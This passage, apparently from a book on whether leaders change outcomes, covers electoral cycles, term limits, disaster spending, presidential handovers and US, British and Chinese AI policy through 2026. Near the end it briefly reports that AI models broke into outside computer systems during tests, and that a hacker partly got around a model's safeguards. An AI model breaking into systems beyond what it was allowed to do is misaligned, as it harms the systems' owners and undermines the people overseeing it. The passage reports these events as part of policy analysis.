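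Merkel's personal influence is clearest in how quickly she made the decision and how she carried it out. She suspended the extension without asking parliament, and in 2013 a court ruled that the order closing one utility's reactors during the suspension had been unlawful. In 2021 the government agreed to pay the utilities about €2.4 billion, mostly for electricity that they could have produced under the 2002 law but not under the fixed closing dates set in 2011. A chancellor who moved more slowly could have avoided much of that bill and still ended nuclear power at about the same time.

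## Do leaders decide differently when an election is near?

Angela Merkel suspended her extension of nuclear power 13 days before a state election that her party was in danger of losing. Nobody can know whether she would have waited if the next election had been two years away, but researchers can study whether leaders in general decide differently when an election is near.

The electoral cycle is the recurring calendar of campaigns, elections, handovers and term limits within which a leader makes decisions. It can affect a crisis by determining who is in office at the time, as in the earlier comparisons of leaders. It can also change how the same leader acts, because a president who faces voters next month may be more cautious, or more reckless, than they would be with three years to go. If any likely rival would have responded to this pressure in the same way, the change in behavior is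 not a leader effect.

Term limits help researchers measure how the wish for re-election affects leaders' decisions. As an election approaches, parliaments get busier and the press gets more hostile whether or not the leader can run again, but only leaders who can run again could lose their job by being voted out. If these leaders change course before elections and those in their last permitted term do not, the wish for re-election is the most likely reason.

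### Lockdowns before elections

Pulejo and Querubín (2021), in *Electoral concerns reduce restrictive measures during the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared national leaders' restrictions during the first wave by how close the next election was and whether the leader could run again. They averaged an index of how strict each government's rules were, from 0 (no restrictions) to 100 (the strictest possible), from the country's first case to 29 May 2020. In an interview with Méndez Beck, in *COVID-19 Governance Series*, they explained that leaders who could run again imposed milder restrictions the closer the next election was. Among leaders who could not run, the election date did not predict how strict the rules were. The difference came from measures likely to hurt the economy, such as closing workplaces.

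Most countries had set their election dates before anyone knew of the virus, which is a strength of the study. Whether a leader can run again is less random. Presidents often face term limits and prime ministers rarely do, so leaders who can run again also differ from those who cannot in political system and region.

Pulejo and Querubín put the effect at 17 points on the index. To illustrate it, they compare Colombia, where President Iván Duque could not run again and the index averaged 76.5, with France, where Emmanuel Macron could run again and it averaged 58.7. The example is weak because neither country's presidential election was near; both were due in spring 2022. France also found its first case almost eight weeks before its lockdown, while Colombia found its first less than three weeks before. An average that starts with the first case therefore includes many more days without a lockdown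 for France.

Grechyna's *Elections and policies* (2024) followed countries that held elections between 2020 and 2022, so each country could be compared with itself over time. After allowing for cases, deaths and trends common to all the countries, it found that governments gradually eased restrictions before elections during the first half of the pandemic but did not change economic support. An earlier version, *Elections and Policies* (2023), traced the easing to poorer countries, less democratic countries and countries where people trust each other less. So the pattern may not hold in rich, established democracies.

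Single countries can be misleading evidence of an election's effect, so comparisons need to allow for trends shared across countries. Poland's government lifted most of its restrictions in the weeks before the presidential election of 28 June 2020, although infections had not fallen substantially, according to *Balancing public health and civil liberties in times of pandemic*. But much of Europe was reopening at the time, including countries with no election due. In the Czech Republic, infections were doubling about every ten days in early September 2020, and *Do elections accelerate the COVID-19 pandemic?* describes a government reluctant to act with Senate elections approaching. However, the parties that wanted strict measures were in opposition or had little bargaining power, so the government might have preferred looser rules even without an election.

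Georgia is a more convincing case because the prime minister gave his reason. Three weeks before the parliamentary election of 31 October 2020, he said that the political process "comes first" and that nobody could stop it. *The Approach to the COVID-19 Pandemic in Georgia* cites an estimate that the election led to at least 100,000 extra cases and 1,250 extra deaths. These figures presumably include people who caught the virus at rallies, so the government's hesitation may account for only part of them.

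### Brazil's mayors in an election year

Brazil held mayoral elections on 15 November 2020, and mayors could serve no more than two terms in a row. Chauvin and Tricaud used this limit to study why women and men who narrowly won in 2016 handled the pandemic differently. The table shows how electing a woman instead of a man changed COVID-19 deaths per 10,000 people.

| Mayors | April–May 2020 | November 2020–January 2021 |
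|---|---|---|
| All | +0.50 | −1.00 |
| Could run again | +0.60 | −1.18 |
| Could not run again | +0.10 | 0.00 |

Towns run by women had about four times as many deaths as those run by men in the first period, when deaths were still rare, and 42% fewer in the last. These differences partly cancelled out, and by the end of January 2021 towns run by women had 1.08 fewer deaths per 10,000 overall. That difference could easily be due to chance, and it is less than half the reduction Bruce and colleagues found for 2020.

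The mayors' orders followed the same pattern. In municipalities with more than 10,000 people, male mayors kept non-essential businesses closed for an average of 14 days in April, about ten days longer than female mayors did. In September and October, female mayors kept them closed for eight more days a month than male mayors did.

If women simply cared more about health than men, or less about the economy, they should have been stricter all year. Chauvin and Tricaud propose instead that voters expect a measure to work less well when a woman orders it. In their model, a mayor who wants to be re-elected chooses the strictness P, from 0 to 1, that voters like best:

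P = ln(λ × p × ψ) ÷ λ

Here ψ (psi) is the size of the threat, p is how likely voters think it is, and λ (lambda) is how effective they expect the mayor's measures to be. With a threat of 3, and λ at 4 for men and 2 for women, the formula gives these results:

| How likely voters think the threat is | Male mayor's strictness | Female mayor's strictness |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.55 | 0.75 |

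Voters who doubt the danger see little point in closing shops, especially if they expect the closure to fail. Once voters are frightened, they want protection, and a mayor has to do more to reassure them if they think the measures are weak.

In the model, the reversal comes from growing fear of the virus, not from the election getting closer. Re-election matters because a mayor who cannot run again has no reason to follow voters' wishes. The table of deaths fits this, since the gap between female and male mayors almost disappears among those in their last term. Chauvin and Tricaud also found that the gap shrank as the mayor's 2016 winning margin grew, and vanished at about ten points, where the mayor presumably had less fear of losing.

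Chauvin and Tricaud conclude that the differences come only from mayors facing re-election, but the data can't support so strong a claim. If eligibility made no difference, chance would produce a contrast this large between mayors who could run again and those who couldn't about 9% of the time in the first period and 14% in the last. Few of the mayors were in their final term, and a rough 95% range for their result in the last period runs from 1.2 fewer deaths to 1.2 more. The true effect among them could therefore be as large as it was among mayors who could run.

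If the explanation is right, then in other close-election comparisons too, the effect of electing a woman would depend on what voters believed and on whether she could run again, so it might not carry over to her second term.

### Term limits and war

Democracies rarely fight one another. One explanation is that they share values, and another is that legislatures and courts slow down the decision to fight. A third is that leaders who want to be re-elected fear that voters will punish them for a costly war. Term limits can help test the third explanation, because a president in a last term has the same legislature and culture as before but cannot be re-elected.

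In *Democratic peace and electoral accountability* (2014), Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi combined data on term limits in 177 countries between 1816 and 2001 with records of conflicts between states. They concluded that accountability to voters is the key reason for the peace between democracies. Their later paper, *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits, and the Sustainability of Peace* (2017), states that two democracies are as likely to fight as any other pair of states if at least one of them limits its leader's terms. In countries with a two-term limit, conflicts are more likely in the second term.

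The later paper explains this with a repeated game, in which leaders keep the peace partly because of the consequences of breaking it. Suppose a term of peace is worth 3 points to a leader. Attacking a neighbour by surprise is worth 4 points in that term, but the hostility that follows makes the next term worth only 1. A leader who expects two terms gets 3 + 3 = 6 points from peace and 4 + 1 = 5 from attacking. A leader in the last term gets 3 points from peace and 4 from attacking, so attacking is the better choice. A neighbour who expects this also has less reason to keep the peace beforehand.

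Term limits, however, are common in the presidential systems of the Americas and rare in Europe's parliamentary ones, so comparisons between countries may reflect other differences between them. Comparing first and second terms in the same country avoids this problem, but second-term presidents are older, more experienced and popular enough to have won twice.

Bertoli and colleagues find that countries start more disputes just after a challenger wins, which seems to suggest the opposite. Both results could be true if new governments make mistakes and departing ones have little to lose.

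Evidence on American presidents fits less well with the idea that elections keep leaders peaceful. In *War Politics*, Hess and Orphanides (1995) found that between 1953 and 1988, the chance that the United States would start or escalate a conflict was over 60% in years when the president was up for re-election and the economy was doing badly. In other years it was about 30%. They argue that a president with a poor economic record can use a conflict to show competence of another kind. With only 36 years of data from one country, a few decisions could have produced the difference.

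Zeigler and colleagues found signs that leaders in 48 democracies with term limits were more likely to start conflicts in their final term, but that a recession raised the risk only among leaders who could still run. The wish for re-election may usually give leaders a reason to avoid war, but a leader who is losing the race may think a small war would win votes.

### Why prevention wins few votes

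Elections can also affect how well a government prepares for a crisis. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra 2009) compared federal spending on natural disasters with the results of five US presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004, in about 3,100 counties. It looked at changes within each county, which removes the effect of lasting differences between counties.

Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.8 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000. They detected no gain in votes from spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and hurricane planning. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

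Yet preparedness was very good value. Healy and Malhotra estimate that 1% more spending on it over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. The extra 1% cost $6.7 million. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so 0.105% of it was $49.4 million, and each dollar saved:

49.4 ÷ 6.7 = $7.37

A flood wall keeps working after the first cycle, but it wears out, and the money could have earned interest elsewhere. To allow for both, they reduce the first cycle's saving by about a third, to $5.00, and make each later saving about a third smaller than the one before. The savings ($5.00, $3.39, $2.30 and so on) add up to about $15.

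These figures are imprecise. The 95% range for the $7.37 estimate is roughly $1.60 to $13. Healy and Malhotra also point out that the next project may be worth less than the average one if governments have already chosen the most urgent projects.

Only direct payments to people and businesses won votes. Voters did not reward relief that went to the whole community, such as clearing debris. They also did not reward preparedness projects, even those that started and finished within one presidential term. This suggests that voters don't ignore preparedness only because its benefits usually arrive under a later president.

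Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters do care about prevention. In their surveys, large majorities of Americans wanted more spending on it, even at the expense of relief or other programmes, and preferred candidates who provided it. Real ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures. Gilens and colleagues suspect that voters seldom hear about prevention, partly because officials underestimate its popularity and don't advertise it. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) reports research that attributes opposition to preparedness spending to missing or mistaken information about its advantages, rather than to a lack of experience with disasters.

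These findings are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's, because the researchers tell survey respondents what an imaginary candidate spent on prevention, whereas few voters know what their real president spent. Voters also rarely notice when prevention works. If Japan's government had made TEPCO protect the Fukushima plant against a 15-metre tsunami, few voters would have learned that this had prevented a disaster. A leader thinking about the next election therefore has little reason to pay for prevention unless someone can make voters notice it.

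### Handovers

When an American president leaves office, most senior officials leave too. The new president has about 4,000 political posts to fill, more than 1,000 of which need Senate approval. Anne Joseph O'Connell (2010), in *Waiting for Leadership*, calculated that between 1977 and 2005 the posts needing Senate approval had no confirmed holder 15% to 25% of the time. A crisis in the first months of a presidency is especially likely to reach a department that still has no confirmed leaders, whoever won the election.

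The dispute over Florida's votes in the 2000 election cut the presidential transition roughly in half. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the delay had made it harder for the new administration to find and confirm key officials. The commission did not show that a full team would have prevented the September 11 attacks.

Departing officials also take knowledge with them. The effect is hard to measure in Washington, where the party in power rarely changes and each change also brings new policies. Brazil's towns again provide better evidence. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022), in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, compared towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost with towns where it narrowly won. A change of party led to higher school staff turnover, and pupils' test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. So replacing a leader with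 an equally good one can still do some harm.

Outgoing governments hurry to finish their work. Jay Cochran (2001), in *The Cinderella Constraint*, found that the US government published about 17% more pages in its official register of regulations in the months after a presidential election than in the same months of other years. Page count is a crude measure, since one long rule may matter less than several short ones. A new administration usually needs a long public procedure to repeal a finished rule, which gives its predecessor a reason to rush. But Congress can overturn recent rules quickly, and in 2017 it struck down 14 from the end of Barack Obama's presidency.

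### How long executive orders last

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies, and the next president can revoke it by signing another. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* describes an April 1992 order in which George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's in February 2001, and Obama reversed Bush's in January 2009, each within weeks of taking office.

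About three-quarters of executive orders have never been revoked. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's in his first year, and Donald Trump revoked 11 of Obama's when he took office in 2017.

These counts are a poor guide to how long a disputed policy will last. Many orders are never revoked because they deal with routine matters or have already served their purpose. Revocations do not always reflect disagreement, either. In 1986, Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders with a single signature, about 23% of all the revocations in one widely used dataset. Including or excluding that day could greatly change the results of an analysis.

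The political scientist Sharece Thrower (2017) argues in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* that an executive order's survival depends both on fixed features of the order and on political conditions that change after the president signs it. A change of president is therefore only one of the risks. In a later essay, *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, Thrower suggests that the way officials draft an order may also affect its survival, which researchers have hardly studied.

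Agencies can also stop enforcing an order that is still formally in effect, and an order can have lasting effects after a president revokes it. By then, agencies may have hired staff, signed contracts or published standards that companies keep using. Agencies had almost 15 months to act on Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI before Trump revoked it in January 2025.

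## How far has AI policy depended on who was in office?

Trump could revoke Biden's order on his own because no statute required what was in it. Congress has never passed a law to regulate frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, so presidents have made most American policy on them through older laws and informal influence. This gives a president unusual freedom. But only two presidents have governed since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and AI improved greatly in those four years, so comparing the two men also means comparing different stages of the technology.

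### What a president can do without Congress

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo written while Biden's order was in force, ranks the laws a president could use to oversee AI. The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, comes first. One section lets the president demand information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Others let the president subsidise production, approve agreements between competitors, and make companies put government contracts first. An approved agreement gives the competitors a defence against antitrust suits, and AI companies could use one to limit how fast they train larger models. In theory a president could also ration chips so that only approved developers got them, but nobody has used the rationing power since the Cold War. The act expires unless Congress renews it.

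Export controls rank next. The Commerce Department lists more than 3,000 items that can't be sent abroad, or to certain countries, without a licence. The list can include software, and "exporting" an item can mean showing it to a foreign citizen inside the United States. A company that sells access to a model online can't easily exclude every foreigner, so an export control can work much like a ban. The rules generally don't apply to software that a developer has published for anyone to download.

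The government also has power over AI companies as a large customer. HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders* describes three orders that Trump signed in July 2025. Two promoted AI exports and data centres, and the third aimed to keep ideological bias out of the AI tools that agencies use. A security designation is a harsher version of the same power. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Defense Department has been fighting in court since February 2026 to label the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk", following a dispute between the two over a contract for classified systems.

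A president needs no legal authority to make an informal request of a company, and a company that wants contracts, permits or export licences has good reason to agree.

Courts are the most obvious limit on presidential power, but an unreliable one. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, points out that more than 40 national emergencies are in force and that judges usually defer when a president cites national security. But in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, and in February 2026 it ruled that an emergency-powers law did not let Trump impose tariffs. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory licensing system for AI models if no statute supported it. A court can act only if someone sues, though, and a company may prefer to settle.

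Congress can pass laws, withhold money and investigate, but it needs two-thirds of both chambers to overcome a veto. States can regulate AI, and a president cannot cancel their laws. The companies also have some power because they own the models and employ most of the people who understand them.

### Biden's order and its revocation

Biden started with voluntary commitments from AI companies. Seven, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made them at the White House in July 2023. Eight more joined in September, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). The companies pledged to test their models internally and externally before release, protect them from theft and share information about risks.

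In his executive order of 30 October 2023, Biden used the Defense Production Act to legally require developers of the most powerful models to report how they trained the models, how they protected them from theft, and how the models performed when testers tried to make them do harm. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, more than any developer was known to have used at the time. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* recounts that the Commerce Department was demanding reports by the end of January 2024. Republicans and some industry groups objected that a law about producing goods could not justify the requirement. The order did not let the government delay or block a release.

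Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, saying that it held back innovation. The Republican platform had promised this six months earlier, so no sudden development in AI explains the timing. Kamala Harris, whom he had beaten, was Biden's vice-president and would almost certainly have kept the order. The revocation therefore easily passes Greenstein's person test if the alternative to Trump is Harris, but probably fails it if the alternative is another Republican, because the promise was the party's as well as Trump's.

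Some of Biden's policy survived. His Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute to test models. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on national security, but it continued to test models. In 2026 the department announced new agreements to test companies' models before release.

### Selling chips to China

AI developers need advanced chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs, and presidents control chip exports almost alone. In Trump's first term, his administration restricted sales of American technology to the Chinese company Huawei. Biden went much further in October 2022, when he banned exports to China of the best AI chips and the machines that make them, and he tightened the rules a year later. A week before he left office, his administration announced limits on chip sales to most of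 the world. Trump's officials dropped those limits in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

Trump then changed course on chip sales to China more than once. In April 2025 his administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within Biden's limits. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump in person, the administration agreed to allow them again, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the much more powerful H200, for a 25% share. In January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its rules to allow this.

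Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deprive Huawei of customers. Critics in both parties replied that China's main weakness in AI was a shortage of computing power, which the sales would remedy.

Trump's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China is the clearest case of a president's personal influence on AI policy. Harris would probably have kept Biden's controls, and another Republican president might well have refused the sales too, since many Republicans in Congress opposed them. Trump blocked the sales in April 2025 and allowed them in July, though the chip had not changed, which suggests that the policy depended on whom he listened to. But the decision had less effect than either side expected at first, because the Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying the H20.

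### The order against state AI laws

Trump also wanted to stop states from regulating AI. Congress refused to do this in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then tried to do it by executive order, which he signed on 11 December.

Ko and Stroud (2026), in *How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism*, explain that Trump's December order cancelled no state law. Trump told agencies to identify and challenge laws they considered onerous, and tied federal money, including broadband funds, to how states regulated AI. In March 2026 the White House published a milder legislative plan. It left out the funding threats and would let states keep policing fraud and protecting consumers and children, but Trump did not withdraw the order.

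The administration argued that companies could not compete with China while obeying fifty sets of rules. Critics answered that the states were acting because Congress had not, and that a president should not use threats to get what Congress had voted down. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that threatening to take away a state's existing funding can be unconstitutional coercion.

Ko and Stroud argue that the order worked by deterrence. In Utah, a bill to impose safety and transparency duties on AI developers had unanimous support in committee but failed after federal officials and companies opposed it. In Arizona, legislators lost interest in a proposal to label misleading AI-generated media. The Justice Department also joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI law.

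These examples are weak evidence at best. Most state bills fail in any year, Ko and Stroud took part in the Arizona discussions themselves, and states kept passing AI laws. A better test would compare the bills that federal officials attacked with similar ones they ignored. Trump's order was a more personal choice than revoking Biden's, because his party was divided, and 17 Republican governors had opposed the ban when Congress considered it.

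### One phone call and sixty days

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The government, which had promised to leave developers alone, then began drafting an order on testing frontier models before release.

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the White House invited the heads of five AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already on their way. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned the president that morning without telling other officials. He reportedly warned that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system and slow American companies. Trump told reporters that he did not want to endanger the country's lead over China.

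Trump's own side disagreed about it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted him to sign. Days earlier, former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked for compulsory testing, a much stronger measure.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process in three steps:

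1. The National Security Agency tests how good a model is at hacking, using classified benchmarks, and decides whether it counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can repair weaknesses early.

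The order also rules out using this process to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The leaked May draft had the same title and disclaimer. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the main difference was the review period, which was 90 days in the draft and 30 in the order. The call seems to have delayed the order by twelve days and helped shorten the review by sixty. An adviser had much to do with this, as with the sparing of Kyoto, but the call worked only because this president was willing to change his mind that day.

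Just Security notes that the order gives the government 30 days before a model's release to trusted partners and sets no deadline for public release. Reports that the 30 days came before public release were slightly wrong.

Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, saw a sharp break with the administration's earlier policy. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called parts of the order a "rehash" of Biden's, according to Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence*. Just Security considered the order a continuation of Trump's approach, because he was still governing through personal discretion and deals with large companies. These views are compatible, because Trump had moved closer to Biden's aim of knowing what new models could do but had chosen a different method.

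### An informal licensing system?

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed compulsory licensing, the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos and on Fable, a version of the same model with more safeguards. Only selected users had access to Mythos, but Anthropic had just released Fable to the public and had to withdraw it. The government's stated concern was that criminals or hostile states could use it for cyberattacks.

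Fable was back on sale by early July. According to the newsletter Nonzero, Anthropic had first given the administration written assurances about its future procedures, which neither side published. On 26 June OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to limit the release. On 8 July the administration approved a general release.

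In early August, officials met the main AI companies at the White House and settled the details of the voluntary framework, but they did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

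The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, concludes that these steps together amount to a licensing system. No single step creates one, but after companies saw what happened to Anthropic, a request from the White House was hard to refuse. The think tank also worries that a president could abuse the system by delaying one company's model while approving a competitor's, or by giving a favoured political group early access, without anyone outside knowing.

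The evidence that the government influenced these releases is strong, since OpenAI said so publicly. It is less clear that this influence amounts to a licensing system. The administration held back two companies' models, one for about three weeks and the other for twelve days. A licence normally comes with published criteria and a right of appeal, and critics object that these holds had neither. Anthropic could have challenged the export controls in court, as it was challenging the Defense Department's designation, but it got Fable back on the market sooner by negotiating.

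Nonzero gives reasons both to support the pause and to worry about it. The pause could be seen as reasonable because Fable's safeguards might not have held. A well-known hacker reported some progress in getting around them within days, and someone who succeeded might have used the model to help design a biological weapon. But during the pause, the government had access to Mythos while the public had neither model, which could help a president who wanted to spy on opponents or flood social media with propaganda. There is no evidence that Trump did either.

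Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar. Any president whose advisers warned of a dangerous new hacking tool would have wanted to slow its release, and export controls were one of the few legal means of doing so within days. But another president might well have published the rules, or avoided the parallel dispute with the same company, which made the decision look like a punishment.

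### "Super Intelligence"

By September several AI companies had disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies should set up:

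- controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor who checks them independently
- a committee of the company's board that receives reports from all the others

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice-President JD Vance praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, signed the accord but called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

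The promises resemble Biden's first step, the voluntary commitments of 2023. Five of the six companies had signed those too, and both sets include outside testing. The two presidents disagreed about almost everything else in AI policy, but both turned to voluntary promises, probably because these were quick and needed no votes in Congress.

The executive order that Trump signed the same day owed far more to him personally, and it is hard to imagine another president issuing it. It told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Trump later wrote that the White House considered anyone who used the old term "THE ENEMY", but the order binds only agencies, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*. The order seems to have little effect beyond confusing people who already used "superintelligence"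 to mean a machine far more capable than any human.

The accord may matter more. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, describes a new White House task force that has to settle disputes between Cabinet factions. On 3 December its chairs and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals. The companies are due to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

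The government's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, belongs to the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff have also begun reporting informally to a White House office, which has raised doubts about their independence. If the president's aides can influence the test results, which models reach the public will depend more on who is president.

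### What would another president have done?

American AI policy changed abruptly when Trump took office in January 2025, and it changed again in 2026 while he was still president. The election explains the first change. The second came a few weeks after the announcement of Mythos, and its most likely cause is that models had become more capable. Politics may also have contributed, since Trump's poll numbers were falling and part of his movement distrusted the AI companies.

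The table gives rough judgements about what Harris or a Republican such as Nikki Haley or Ron DeSantis would have done in Trump's place. Haley and DeSantis both ran against him for the 2024 Republican nomination.

| Decision | Would Harris have done it? | Would another Republican? |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke Biden's order | Almost certainly not | Probably |
| Allow H200 sales to China | Probably not | Perhaps not |
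| Threaten states over their AI laws | Probably not | Possibly |
| Seek early access to models after Mythos | Almost certainly | Probably |
| Restrict Fable for a few weeks | Possibly | Possibly |
| Rename AI | No | No |

On this reading, presidents differed most when the danger from AI seemed distant and the choice depended on ideas about regulation or trade. They would probably have differed less once a model could plainly help people break into computers, which fits Dyson's argument that in an emergency one response starts to look like the only sensible one. But presidents who agreed on the aim could still choose very different methods. Trump chose secret rules and negotiations with individual companies, while Harris would have started with Biden's reporting system already in place.

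Under that system, officials might have learned about Mythos earlier, because Anthropic would have had to report the model's training and its test results. It is hard to say how much earlier, since the testing centre already had voluntary agreements with some developers. Nobody has measured how any of these policies affected the number of cyberattacks or the safety of the models, so the evidence that presidents changed policy is stronger than the evidence that they changed outcomes.

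Trump's change of course is also weaker evidence than it seems that circumstances shape AI policy more than presidents do. Even if circumstances forced him to change course after sixteen months, he still determined what happened during those months. If AI improves quickly, a delay of that length could matter more than the policy the government finally adopts.

### Britain after Sunak

Britain's government changed party without reversing its approach to AI. In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a plan that relied on existing regulators and paid little attention to extreme risks. That spring prominent researchers warned that advanced AI might threaten humanity, and Sunak met the heads of the leading AI companies. In June he announced an international summit on AI safety.

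Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Sunak also created the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind, to test advanced models. He said he would not rush to regulate AI.

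Any British prime minister would have had to respond to ChatGPT, but hosting the first international AI safety summit within a year of its release was much less predictable. Rishi Sunak had a strong personal interest in technology. His main rivals when he became prime minister in October 2022 were Penny Mordaunt and Boris Johnson, and nothing suggests that either would have made AI safety such a priority. So the summit probably depended on Sunak being in office, though other governments would have set up bodies to test AI eventually. The United States announced its own during the summit.

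Keir Starmer's Labour Party won power in July 2024. It had promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models, but by the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a bill. Starmer kept the AI Safety Institute, but in February 2025 his government renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to focus more on crime and national security and less on issues such as bias. That month Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris.

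Sunak's institute outlasted him, while Starmer's more ambitious promise stalled. Other governments continued the summits, though with less emphasis on safety. The British and American testing bodies both survived a change of party, and both lost "safety" from their names within four months of each other. Leaders as different as Starmer and Trump made almost the same change, which suggests they were responding to shared circumstances, such as competition with China or pressure for economic growth.

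### China, where the leader has not changed

Xi Jinping has led the Chinese Communist Party since 2012, five years before the government published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. China has had only one leader for as long as AI has been a national priority, so its AI policy cannot be compared under different leaders.

In China, both the party and the state have authority over AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, is also the office of a party commission that Xi chairs. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass its security review before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public, so China openly has the kind of licensing that the White House denies having. Other ministries handle industrial policy and research, and provincial governments pay for many of the data centres. Xi can overrule all of them, but he cannot make every decision himself,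 and outsiders rarely learn which ones he made.

Chinese policy has also changed without a change of leader. The authorities punished large technology companies from late 2020, then began courting them again as the economy weakened and competition with America grew. The research on autocrats suggests that a different leader could change a great deal, especially as Xi Jinping has removed the term limit on his presidency and has no obvious rival, but this is an inference from other countries and other kinds of policy.

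### What the midterms change

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, which they will control from 3 January 2027. Trump remains president, but the election changes the constraints on him.

A change in who controls Congress may affect AI legislation less than the headlines suggest. The Democrats are preparing many bills on AI and data centres, whereas the outgoing Republican Congress mostly promoted AI and declined to restrict it, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). But Trump can veto any of these bills, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. The Democrats' best chance may be to attach AI rules to a defence or spending bill that he needs, or to find proposals that his own supporters like, such as compulsory testing, which Bannon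 and his allies have already asked for.

Congressional investigations don't need the president's signature. Bracy explains in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* that Democrats will chair the committees and can issue subpoenas. They could demand the unpublished testing framework, Anthropic's written assurances and the records behind the decision to restrict Fable. Chip exports are another target. In *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, Hendrix and Jackson (2026) quote Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, promising a "wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department.

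Trump keeps his powers over exports, government purchasing and security designations, and a president who can't get laws through Congress has more reason to use them. But informal deals with companies may become harder, because a company may now have to explain under oath a promise it made privately to the White House. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to its clients, warns AI companies to be careful about making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and state prosecutors.

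## How much could it matter which leader is in office when transformative AI arrives?

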